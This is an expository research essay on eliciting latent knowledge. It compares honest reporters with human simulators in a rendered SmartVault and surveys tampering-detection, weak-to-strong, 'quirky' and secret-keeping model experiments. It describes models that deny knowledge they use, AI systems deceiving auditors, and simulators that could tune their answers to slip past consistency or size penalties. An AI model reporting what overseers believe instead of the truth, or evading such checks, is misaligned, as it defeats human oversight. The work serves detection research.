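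The side camera also affects how we should interpret a successful test. In the ordinary training episodes, a person who sees only the last frame, a person who sees all 40 frames and a person who sees both cameras would give the same answers. The labels therefore fit a simulator of any of them, although only the first person supplied them. The picture test rules out a simulator of the person who sees only the last frame. A harder trick might rule out a simulator of the person who sees all 40 frames, but it would not rule out simulators of people who see even more. The last simulator in this series is of someone who has the scene state itself. On questions the renderer can check, it gives the same answers as an honest reporter with the same latents.

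Some methods deliberately aim for answers that a better-informed evaluator would approve. Harris and colleagues train a model on feedback of varying quality, labelled by quality, and hope that in deployment it can use its latent knowledge to give the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. An evaluator who was always right would approve only true answers, so complete success would look like honesty. A withheld-truth test could check whether the model outperforms the best evaluator in its training, at least on questions the scorer can grade. It could not show that the model would match an ideal evaluator on questions no scorer can grade.

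### Why failing counts for more than passing

Suppose the reporter gets only two of the 20 picture scenes right, as one would expect from a plain human simulator. A direct translator or a thorough simulator should get about 18. Even if each of them had a 1 per cent chance of a fault that lowered its success rate to 0.1 in all the scenes, this result would reduce the probability that the reporter is a direct translator from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. A pass would raise it only to about 50 per cent.

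Some reporters that see through this trick would be fooled by a better one, so a pass does not show that a reporter is honest. A failure is more informative, because an honest reporter whose predictor has the hidden fact should not be fooled.

A failure also counts against the method that produced the reporter. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal once they find any plausible case in which it fails. They set this standard because they fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. By that standard, one sound failure in a rendered vault would be enough to reject the method, but passing any number of these tests would not show that it works in every case.

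Christiano and colleagues' reason for using tidy Bayes nets as a test case also applies to a vault with one arm, one diamond and one bin. If a method cannot get a reporter to mention a theft that the predictor tracked from start to finish, we have little reason to trust it with thefts that are harder to track.

A team that doesn't require a worst-case guarantee can still learn from a pass. The labels fitted the plain human simulator and the direct translator equally well, so something else must have led training away from the plain simulator. It might have been a penalty the team added or a tendency of the network itself. If one method passes in 18 of 20 runs and another in 2 of 20, the team has good reason to prefer the first.

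Failing the test is strong evidence that the reporter is not a direct translator only if the predictor kept track of the diamond. The team should therefore check the predictor's forecasts of what appears when the arm lowers the picture. Without that check, the team might put the chance that the predictor failed to track the diamond at 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The same two correct answers out of 20 would then leave a 19 per cent probability that the reporter was a direct translator with a poor predictor.

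Another possible flaw is that the reporter did not understand the question, in which case its wrong answer would not be an instance of the failure. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model understands well enough if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question. A small network trained only on the vault can't do that. It learns what "on the pedestal" means only from the labels, which fit the question "Does the last frame show a diamond on the pedestal?" just as well. If it answers "yes" in the picture scenes, it may be correctly answering that question instead.

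A large language model that can also process video would be a better subject in this respect, because it has learned from text what a diamond is and what it means for one to be on a pedestal. If it failed, the failure would be harder to attribute to ignorance of these concepts. But its training text probably also includes many stories in which thieves hold a picture in front of a security camera. If it passed, the team would have to consider whether it had used the predictor's knowledge of this particular theft or had recognised a familiar trick.

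## Experiments that withheld the truth from training

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with the rendered vault, which would combine a predictor of images or video, a reporter trained on labels from someone who sees only part of each scene, and grades computed from the full scene state. The most similar experiments use text or ordinary image labels, and they differ in how much of the truth they include in training. To interpret their results, we need to know who supplied the labels, who graded the answers, and whether the researchers measured how an imitator of the labeller would have scored.

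### Pictures that fit two rules

Image researchers have a related kind of test, in which two features always match in the labelled pictures but not in later ones. One benchmark uses faces with a word printed on them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and other faces always carry "SAD", so a network can fit the labels equally well by classifying the expression or the word. The unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of expression and word. A smiling face marked "SAD" distinguishes the two kinds of network, much as the picture of the diamond distinguishes a direct translator from a plain human simulator.

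*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes a method for ambiguous data of this sort. The method uses unlabelled examples from the new setting to learn several different rules that all fit the original labels, then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose one. A few labels can be enough because each may eliminate many candidates. If every label rules out half of the remaining rules, three labels reduce eight rules to one.

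But someone has to supply those labels. Anyone can settle the ambiguity of a face marked "SAD" by looking at whether it is smiling, whereas the SmartVault's owner can't spot a well-hidden theft by looking. The method may help a team find both an honest reporter and a human simulator among its candidates, but the team would still need another way to choose between them.

Video research offers even less evidence. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) traces a circuit for actions and their outcomes in a video model, and discusses eliciting latent knowledge as related work. This kind of analysis can show where a model represents an outcome without comparing an honest reporter with one that imitates a human.

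### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into code. Each example is a short Python program that creates a vault, a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber then take several actions, which may remove the diamond, add decoys or rewrite the vault's functions. At the end, the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The true answer depends only on whether a diamond object is still in the list.

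In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites two functions so that the vault always reports a diamond's shine and always prints the word. The robber then removes the diamond, and all three measurements still look right. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements look right and the diamond is there.

The predictor is a small language model for code that learns to predict the measurements from a program. To make it report on the diamond, the researchers have 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always agree with the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs are fake positives, but the training data doesn't mark them. The three measurements therefore act as the labeller, and the actual content of the list is the scorer. An imitating reporter would instead answer whether all the measurements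 will look right.

A reporter's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A perfect imitator would score 0.5, because the measurements look the same in both cases. A trained imitator might do better if it is less confident about programs in which something odd happens. Roger and colleagues included a trained imitator among their baselines, so they measured its score rather than assuming it.

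They had the true answer for every program, so they could easily have put a few labelled fakes in the trusted set. They left the fakes out for two reasons. In practice, labelling a fake would require an additional check, such as a person's judgement, and they wanted methods that still work when tampering fools that check too. People may also be unable to construct a good fake while understanding it well enough to be sure of the truth. The human operator in the SmartVault had the same difficulty.

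The most successful technique relies on failed tampering. In some untrusted programs the measurements disagree, for instance because a decoy has a diamond's hardness but not its shine. A probe learns to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, in which the measurements never disagree. It can then detect signs of tampering without having seen a labelled example of fully successful tampering. This probe scored 0.93. Another probe, which learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones in the hope that fakes look stranger, scored 0.91. A third technique retrained the whole model and scored 0.89, but half of its procedure scored 0.90 by itself, and Roger and colleagues doubt their own explanation of why the technique works.

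It is unclear how close these scores are to the best possible. The researchers say in their summary of the datasets that four techniques come close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their results section they say that none does. The techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs and worked about as well on kinds of action that the researchers had held out of training.

Results on the other datasets were worse. In one, the task is to judge whether a function is correct, and the measurements are test cases. A function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted examples are functions of at most four lines. No technique beat the simple baselines on this dataset. Another dataset consists of stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors. GPT-4 wrote the stories,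 predicted what the auditors would find and decided whether the profit was real, so the "truth" is only GPT-4's opinion. Techniques that relied on the trusted stories alone could score well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fake profits above real ones.

Even the good result on the diamond programs, a score of 0.93, does not show that the probe had found the predictor's representation of the diamond. Roger and colleagues left out of the test a large class of programs in which the diamond is present and all the measurements look right, but at least one would have looked right without it. In the rendered vault, this would be like a scene in which the arm holds up a picture of the diamond although the real one is still on its pedestal. A reporter on the diamond should answer "yes", whereas a detector of suspicious activity would raise an alarm. Without such cases, the test cannot tell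 the two apart. The omission suited Roger and colleagues, who wanted to discourage tampering and could use either kind of detector.

Although the true answers did not affect the training labels, Roger and colleagues used them to set the proportion of fakes and to choose which techniques to present in the main text. The data were also fixed, so no AI system was trying to find kinds of tampering that the probes would miss.

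They trained small models instead of asking a large one whether the diamond was there. They argue that in the hard cases a prompt would probably elicit "humans think there is a diamond", because the text that language models learn from contains no answers that required superhuman understanding. This is the human-simulator failure, which they assumed here and did not measure.

### Strong students and weak teachers

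Detecting measurement tampering is a special case of a broader problem, in which a strong model learns from unreliable labels and should end up more reliable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem using labels from a weaker model. The strong model is scored against the true answers, but it could learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes instead of answering correctly.

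A common way to report such results is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model when it trains on true labels. Suppose a teacher answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, its student answers 75 correctly, and the ceiling is 80. The student has recovered three quarters of the gap, and it cannot be a perfect copy of its teacher. But it may still have copied many of the teacher's mistakes. All 25 of its wrong answers could be among the teacher's 40, or none of them could. To find out, researchers have to look separately at the questions that the teacher got wrong.

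Harris and colleagues cite these experiments, in which strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors. In one variation, Burns and colleagues first gave the strong models unsupervised training on material related to the task, which reliably brought them closer to the truth. Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that a student can correct a teacher more easily when the right concept is already prominent in the student's latents. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues suggest a complementary explanation, since they predict copying only where the student can learn to predict the teacher's mistakes.

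A weak model may be a poor substitute for a person. Its mistakes can be irregular, and the student is unlikely to have learned about them beforehand. But language models train on an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they believe and why, so a mistaken person may be much easier for them to imitate than a mistaken network. If so, experiments with weak teachers would make the human simulator look less likely than it is.

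### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular systematic mistake when it contains Bob. On addition problems, for example, the character Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve subjects.

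Each subject also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition. Mallen and colleagues call the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. In their main test, they train a linear probe on the model's latents to predict Alice's answers to easy questions, then check whether it gives the right answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts.

The probe could fit the training labels by reporting either the right answer or what the model is about to say, because the model answers correctly in Alice's prompts. These two rules give different answers in Bob's prompts. In this setup, the labeller is Alice on easy questions, the scorer has the true answers to the hard ones, and the alternative that imitates is a probe that follows the model's output.

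Mallen and colleagues measured how often this imitation occurred. They used questions on which Alice and Bob disagree and a score similar to Roger and colleagues', with 1 for a probe fully aligned with Alice and 0 for one fully aligned with Bob. Probes on the network's middle layers mostly agreed with Alice, even in Bob's prompts. Some probes on later layers matched the model's output instead.

On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79 on average. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained and tested with the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. The figure was 89 per cent when the probe did not also have to generalise from easy to hard questions. More capable base models tended to give better results. Mallen and colleagues also confirmed that the models still had the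 relevant knowledge when they answered as Bob, because a probe trained on true answers in Bob's prompts did almost as well as one trained on them in Alice's.

They also tried to detect Bob's answers without working out the right ones. They trained a detector on the latents from Alice's easy questions only, then used it to flag cases that looked unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of up to 0.95. In some cases, the detector could have been responding to Bob's name in the prompt. But it did best on subjects where the model had learned to answer differently as Bob, so it probably detected more than the name.

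This is the clearest published case of a reporter that learns from easy, truthful examples and then contradicts the model's false output. It differs from the SmartVault, however, because the language models had trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The probes never saw the withheld answers, but that training may have helped create the latents that the probes read. A predictor that learns only from camera footage is never trained on correct answers about diamonds.

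The choice of layer matters too. Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as it does at the best layer, judged on the type of question it was trained on. Applying this rule doesn't require the withheld answers, but they adopted it partly because they had seen that middle layers gave better results in Bob's prompts. A team with a real vault could not check whether the rule carries over.

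### Whose opinion has the probe found?

Every correct answer in the quirky tests is also Alice's answer, so a probe that had found Alice's opinion would score as well as one that had found the truth. Alice plays the same role as the simulated person who sees everything in the rendered vault.

Farquhar and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2023 against unsupervised probes, which train without answers: they can find a character's opinion instead of the truth. The objection is easiest to see with contrast-consistent search, a method that uses pairs of statements such as "The diamond is in the room" and "The diamond is not in the room". The probe gives the statements probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training tries to minimise

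(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability of one half.

Suppose a thief has left a convincing fake, and the latents represent both the theft and the guard's belief that the diamond is safe. A probe that finds the truth gives probabilities of 0 and 1, and a probe that finds the guard's belief gives 1 and 0. Both have a loss of 0, because the guard's belief is as consistent as the truth and the formula has no term that favors the truth. The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers need some labels to decide that.

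Mallen and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and a related unsupervised method on their quirky models. Encouragingly, both rarely switched to imitating the model's output. But when trained on Alice's easy questions, each method recovered only 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard ones. An unsupervised method should be able to use all the questions, including those nobody can label. When Mallen and colleagues trained the methods on all the questions, contrast-consistent search recovered just 15 per cent and the related method 36 per cent.

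Contrast-consistent search was also sensitive to wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67 per cent of the gap when all the questions had the same format and about −1 per cent when they came in many different styles. The best supervised method fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. Consistency alone was therefore a weak guide to the truth, even in models that had trained on it. The results do not show that the unsupervised probes had found Bob's opinion, because a probe that found some irrelevant feature would also score badly.

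More recent work tries to add evidence that the model uses what a probe finds. *MechELK* (2026) says contrast-consistent search struggles with complex multi-step reasoning, and proposes a three-step procedure. The procedure locates latents that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out accidental correlations, and then changes the model's activations so that the model expresses the knowledge. *MechELK* reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases in which the model's output was wrong or evasive.

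That figure would be more informative about imitation if it came with how often the same procedure "identifies" knowledge that a model does not have, and how well it performs on questions that people systematically get wrong. The second comparison would help because a reporter that simulated a well-informed person could also correct many of a language model's ordinary mistakes.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

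Harris and colleagues label feedback by its quality, a method they call evaluation-conditioned training. In effect, developers who use it deliberately train an evaluation simulator and then change the evaluator.

The experiment on one-digit sums used a label that gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage. Models were trained with labels from 33 to 100 per cent, and the final test used a label of 0 per cent. Some training runs learned to follow the description and others did not. Average accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for models trained without labels. Models trained with randomly shuffled labels reached 48.4 per cent, so the gain came from the information in the labels and not from the extra text.

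The error rates that accompany these figures are harder to interpret. The false-positive rate seems to count wrongly accepted sums as a share of all the questions, about half of which contained a wrong sum, rather than as a share of the wrong sums alone, which is the usual meaning. Before training, the model had a false-positive rate of 47.4 per cent and an accuracy of 52.6 per cent. The two figures add up to exactly 100, which makes more sense if the rate is a share of all the questions. The untrained model would then have accepted about 95 per cent of wrong sums, which fits Harris and colleagues' description of it as strongly sycophantic. On the usual meaning, it accepted only 47.4 per cent of them and was close to guessing. After evaluation-conditioned training, the reported rate averaged 21.6 per cent, which would mean that the model still accepted about 43 per cent of wrong sums.

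Either way, this experiment did not withhold the truth from training. The labeller was a reward formula that took the correct sum as an input and also rewarded the model for agreeing with the user. For every label below about 67 per cent, rejecting a wrong sum already brought a higher reward than accepting it, so the final test measured whether the model would extend a pattern it had met in training. Harris and colleagues also tested each run every 50 steps with a label from the range they had kept out of training, and used the results to decide which version to keep. They did measure the imitating alternative, a model that goes along with the user, but a model could succeed without reporting any information that the reward formula lacked.

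The other experiment tested political balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses from four political perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on them. In evaluation-conditioned training, each prompt named the perspective of its response. The test prompts specified an unbiased perspective, which had not occurred in training, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated opposing requests even-handedly.

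The model trained with the labels was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of 1,350 pairs of requests, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent with shuffled ones. The original Llama model had scored 82.0 per cent before training on slanted text, though it refused requests more often. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative, because the judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training responses and may favour its style. They did measure the imitating alternative, a model that reproduces the slant of its training text, but the scorer gave an opinion about balance, and there was no hidden fact for the model to report.

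With this approach, a model might use the label as a clue to who is really evaluating it instead of believing the description. If told that its judge knows everything, it might infer that the judge is still a person watching a screen, and answer to suit that person. This problem matters more for the SmartVault than for sums. Harris and colleagues expect a model to take such labels seriously to some extent, but they are uncertain and think the problem needs more attention.

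A rendered vault could test this with a real hidden fact. Some labellers could see one frame of each episode and others ten or twenty, and every training label could include a description of the labeller. The team could then give the model a description of someone who saw everything, and grade its answers against a scene state that nobody had used in training or to choose between runs.

### Models with secrets

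Researchers can also plant the hidden knowledge themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appears in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it with methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs, and also with methods that examined its internal values.

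Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended the idea to three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, writes replies that suit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another language model, the auditor, receives the results of an elicitation technique and tries to guess the secret. The researchers, who know the secret, grade the guess.

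The most effective techniques used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues it, possibly revealing the secret. Many of the other techniques, including some that read the model's internal values, also beat simple baselines.

These experiments withhold the truth from the auditor, and the model demonstrably uses the knowledge that it denies. But the model gives the false answer because it was trained to deny something, and a person looking at the evidence might not reach the same answer. Someone who reads enough hints in a game of Taboo can often guess the word. A human simulator with access to the hints might therefore pass, and Cywiński and colleagues were not trying to rule one out. The prefilling technique also doesn't train a reporter, so there is no labeller whose mistakes a reporter could learn.

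Other recent methods do train a reporter. Activation oracles (Karvonen et al., 2026) are decoders that learn to interpret another model's activations, so they closely fit the definition of a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an additional persona inside the model, so that the persona can draw on the model's latents when it reports.

A reporter's direct access to the latents does not show which kind of reporter training produced, because a human simulator uses the latents too. An activation oracle would still need to be tested on questions its trainers would get wrong, with the true answers withheld from training.

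The imitators that researchers have measured so far predict a program's output, copy a model, or follow the habits of a user or an invented character. None of them simulates a person watching a scene. The table shows who supplied the labels and the grades in each experiment.

| Experiment | Labeller | Scorer | Imitating alternative | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Three measurements | The final contents of the vault | Predicting whether all the measurements will look right | Measured as a baseline |
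| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker model | True answers | Copying the weaker model's mistakes | Partly measured: a student that beats its teacher is not a perfect copy |
| Quirky models, supervised probes | Alice, on easy questions | True answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts | Reporting what the model will say | Measured |
| Quirky models, unsupervised probes | None, except to decide which end of the scale means "true" | True answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts | Reporting a character's opinion | Measured for Bob; Alice's opinion is identical to the truth |
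| Sums with a described evaluator | A reward formula that uses the correct sum | The correct sum | Agreeing with the user | Measured, but the truth entered training |
| Political responses with a described evaluator | Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing from four perspectives | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reproducing the slant of the training text | Measured, but there was no hidden fact |
| Models with secrets | None for the prefilling technique | Researchers who know the secret | Repeating the model's denial | Built into the model; nobody measured a human simulator |

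## Evidence about how the reporter computes its answer

Christiano and colleagues think that judging a reporter by its answers alone is probably not enough. They therefore also look at the reporter's parameters and computations, and add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, training should prefer whichever has the smaller penalty.

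Christiano and colleagues try five penalties that should be larger for a human simulator than for an honest reporter. For each one, they also find a possible case in which the simulator's penalty would be smaller. Rendered scenes cannot rule these cases out, but they let a team measure the penalties on both kinds of reporter. The team can train an honest reporter on answers from the full scene state and a human simulator on a labeller's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

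### Size

A human simulator must contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. A direct translator seems likely to be smaller, because it needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's latents. Training could penalise size, measured as the sum of the reporter's squared parameters. Developers could also train a separate reporter for each question, so that a translator would need only a few concepts while a simulator might still need the person's entire model of the world.

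The counterexample is a very large predictor, for which the translator may become larger than the simulator. The same could happen in the Game of Life with big enough objects. The simulator's size depends only on the person's model, but the translator's size has no obvious limit.

A team could find out which reporter is smaller by training rendered-world predictors of several sizes and shrinking each reporter until its accuracy falls below 95 per cent. Suppose the translator needs 2,000 parameters for a predictor with 1 million parameters and 20,000 for one with 100 million, while the simulator needs 50,000 for both. If the translator's size keeps growing with the square root of the predictor's and the simulator's stays constant, the two reporters will be the same size when the predictor has 625 million parameters.

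This estimate would be rough, since training may not find the smallest reporter that works. The rendered test might also make the simulator look larger than it would be in practice. A predictor of the real world needs to model people, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a simulator could reuse the predictor's model instead of learning its own. It could not do this with a predictor of coloured blocks, which does not need to model people.

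### Computation time

The simulator must reason through the person's model to answer even one question. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the translator may be able to look up the result. The translator's speed advantage could grow as predictors become more powerful, which is a reason to penalise slow reporters.

The penalty fails if the training questions are easy to reason about, because the simulator is then fast, while a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to consult many of them. Harder questions do not help if neither reporter can answer them, as with questions about the contents of a well-encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues still find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, because they cannot rule out a dataset that would give the translator a large enough speed advantage.

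A renderer could help look for such a dataset. The scenes might contain 5, 10 or 20 tangled strings, few enough for a person to trace, and the predictor might forecast what moves when the arm pulls one end. To do this well, it has to compute which ends belong to the same string. The team could then count the operations each reporter uses as the number of strings grows. If the simulator's count rises steeply and the translator's does not, a penalty on computation time should favour the translator on these scenes.

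### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last. A human simulator needs that forecast, whereas a direct translator can read the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues call the late variables "downstream" and propose penalising a reporter for all the computation used to produce the values it reads. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

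In the story about the fake screen that rips after the theft, the translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip on camera.

But sometimes a reporter can infer what a person will believe before it can infer the facts. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera to always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, the reporter can infer that a person will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that a person will believe so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty may favour a dishonest reporter.

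In a rendered world, the team can fit probes to each layer of the predictor and find the earliest layer where a probe can recover the diamond's true position and the earliest where one can recover the labeller's verdict. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes a similar layer-by-layer search for physical information in video models. Some of its probes keep the parts of the picture separate, because averaging over them can hide where things are.

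The results may differ a lot between models. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) used probes to predict which of two objects in a rendered room is closer to the camera. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the values entering the language model was right 99.7 per cent of the time. In Gemma-4-12B, the same kind of probe was right only 66.0 per cent of the time, although accuracy was nearly perfect one layer later. Zou and Marttinen point out that such probes show where a fact becomes easy to read with a linear rule, which may be later than where the information first appears.

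### Compatibility with other predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, but those variables would mean something else in another predictor. A human simulator depends only on the variables that hold the footage, so it should work with every predictor that stores footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. Nobody can count them all, so their algorithm searches for a simpler predictor with which the reporter's answers still look plausible, and penalises the reporter if the search succeeds easily.

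To avoid this penalty, a human simulator could store a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers when it is given a different one, so that it works with only one predictor. The description can be short even when the predictor is huge. For example, a model of physics may track an enormous number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

A team could train 20 predictors on the same rendered episodes, with the same fixed final layers for producing video, so that all of them store footage in a common format. The team could then attach each reporter to all 20 predictors and count how many it works with. A translator should work with about one, and an ordinary simulator should work with all 20. A simulator that checks which predictor it is attached to would also work with only one, so the team would need to measure how many extra parameters that check requires.

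### Inconsistency across episodes

A human simulator can give plausible answers about each episode and still produce an odd pattern across many of them. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which some action sequences have a property X that looks harmless, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor assigns sequences with X a 49 per cent chance of tampering with the camera and, independently, a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who does not understand X would put both chances at 1 per cent.

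When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator reports what the person would believe, which is that either someone tampered with the camera or the vault stopped the robber, with equal probability and almost never both. Over all episodes with X, it therefore reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time, a safe diamond about 25 per cent of the time, and both less than 1 per cent of the time. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time, a safe diamond 1 per cent of the time, and both about 0.5 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected if the two are independent. Training could penalise the simulator's unexplained negative correlation.

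A more elaborate simulator could search for correlations that would expose it as a simulator and adjust its answers to remove them. It would need to identify where the person's expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times to find these errors would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal enough of them. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the person's model, running this second model takes almost no compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

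The team could render 10,000 episodes with property X and compare the reporter's percentages with the true ones from the scene states. It could also train a simulator to pass the check and measure how much extra computation that takes.

### Exchanging the latents of two episodes

A team can also change the latents directly and see whether the reporter's answer changes. This requires two episodes with the same footage but different scene states. In an adapted version of the rendered vault, the arm starts both episodes by placing a large picture of the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera. Behind the picture, the arm closes its gripper on air in episode A, and picks up the diamond and drops it in the bin in episode B. The camera records the same 40 frames in both episodes, so only the commands distinguish them to an observer.

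The test has six steps:

1. Run the predictor on both episodes and save the latents. Check that it forecasts the same footage for both. Then add commands that remove the picture, and check that it forecasts a diamond in A and an empty pedestal in B.
2. Use other episodes to find the latents that encode the diamond's position, for example with probes.
3. Run episode A again, but replace those latents with their values from B. Leave the other latents alone and let the later layers run as usual.
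4. Check that the predictor still forecasts the same 40 frames, but now forecasts an empty pedestal if the arm removes the picture.
5. Ask the reporter whether the diamond is on the pedestal.
6. Repeat the exchange in the opposite direction and with many other pairs.

In step 5, the reporter receives the latents that encode the diamond's position (*u*) from B and the remaining latents (*v*) from A. A direct translator reads *u* and answers "no", while a plain human simulator uses the footage in *v* and still answers "yes".

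An unchanged answer is weak evidence by itself, because the exchange may have failed to affect the reporter. The team therefore also exchanges the latents that encode the footage between two other episodes. The diamond stays on its pedestal in both, but the footage shows a diamond in one and an empty pedestal in the other.

| Does exchanging the state change the answer? | Does exchanging the footage change the answer? | What this supports | What else could explain it |
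|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A direct translator | A simulator of someone with more cameras |
| No | Yes | A plain human simulator | A reporter that reads a second copy of the state and misunderstood the question |
| Yes | Yes | A reporter that uses both | An exchange that moved too much |
| No | No | Neither reporter | An exchange that missed the latents the reporter reads |

Unlike the picture test, this test can sometimes distinguish a direct translator from a thorough simulator, which draws the best human-style conclusion from all the footage and commands. If the thorough simulator reaches that conclusion from the commands in *v*, its answer will still match episode A. But a simulator of someone with a side camera would use *u* to predict what that camera shows, so its answer would change as the direct translator's does.

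### How an exchange can mislead

Replacing latents can disturb a model even when the new values carry no relevant information. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes two controls for this. In the first, the replacement values come from the same image, and the output was identical in all 59 checks. In the second, the model has to count objects, and the values come from an image in which one object has a new colour but the count is the same. Similarly, in the rendered vault, replacing the latents with those from an episode that differs only in the colour of the bin should not change the answer.

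The choice of layer also affects what an exchange of latents can show. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports exchanging the final token's latents between two inputs, usually with 100 pairs per model. Exchanges at early layers left the original answer unchanged. At later layers, the model gave the answer belonging to the other input's position in the order of objects, and later still it gave the other input's answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the transition occurred at layers 22 to 25 of 36. A late exchange may therefore carry over a finished answer and show little about how the model reached it. Exchanging the predictor's latents before the reporter has computed anything avoids this problem, unless the predictor already represents what a person would say.

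The check on the predictor in the first step is also essential. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) rendered pairs of videos that were identical outside a hidden region. In one video a ball continued through the region, and in the other it vanished. They tested the predictor in V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts the internal representation of missing parts, to see whether it filled in something closer to the ball or to empty background. With the largest part of the frame still visible, one version of the model predicted something closer to the ball in 92 per cent of 60 scenes immediately after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later.

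The information was still in the encoder, which processes the visible footage. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, a probe could detect from the encoder what the box contained. The same probe detected the ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. A team that probed only the encoder might conclude that the model represented the ball's location, swap latents in the predictor, and mistake the lack of effect for evidence of human simulation.

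Additional training on rendered containers made this predictor favour the ball in every scene. It also raised the predictor's score on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark of physical understanding, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but training without the containers raised the score just as much. Xie and Alanwar conclude that, for these versions of the model, the benchmark score does not indicate whether the predictor keeps track of a hidden object.

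### Strengthening what a model represents about depth

Zou and Marttinen also used their rendered rooms to test the effect of strengthening a fact in a model's latents. Each picture contains two objects, and the model has to say which is closer to the camera. Closer objects usually appear lower in a picture, but in 500 of the scenes the closer one is higher. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in only 42.8 per cent of these scenes, although the closer object could be read from its latents in 99.0 per cent.

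To obtain this reading, Zou and Marttinen average the latents for each object's part of the picture and compute the difference *d* between the two averages. They also fit a direction *v* on other scenes, so that the sign of *v*·*d* indicates which object is closer. The intervention then adds a multiple of *v* to one object's latents and subtracts it from the other's, which strengthens whatever order the model already represents without using the correct answer for the scene.

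This raised the share of correct answers from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent. Random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the direction pushed the answers the other way. The latents that encode depth can therefore affect the model's answers, though they often have too little influence.

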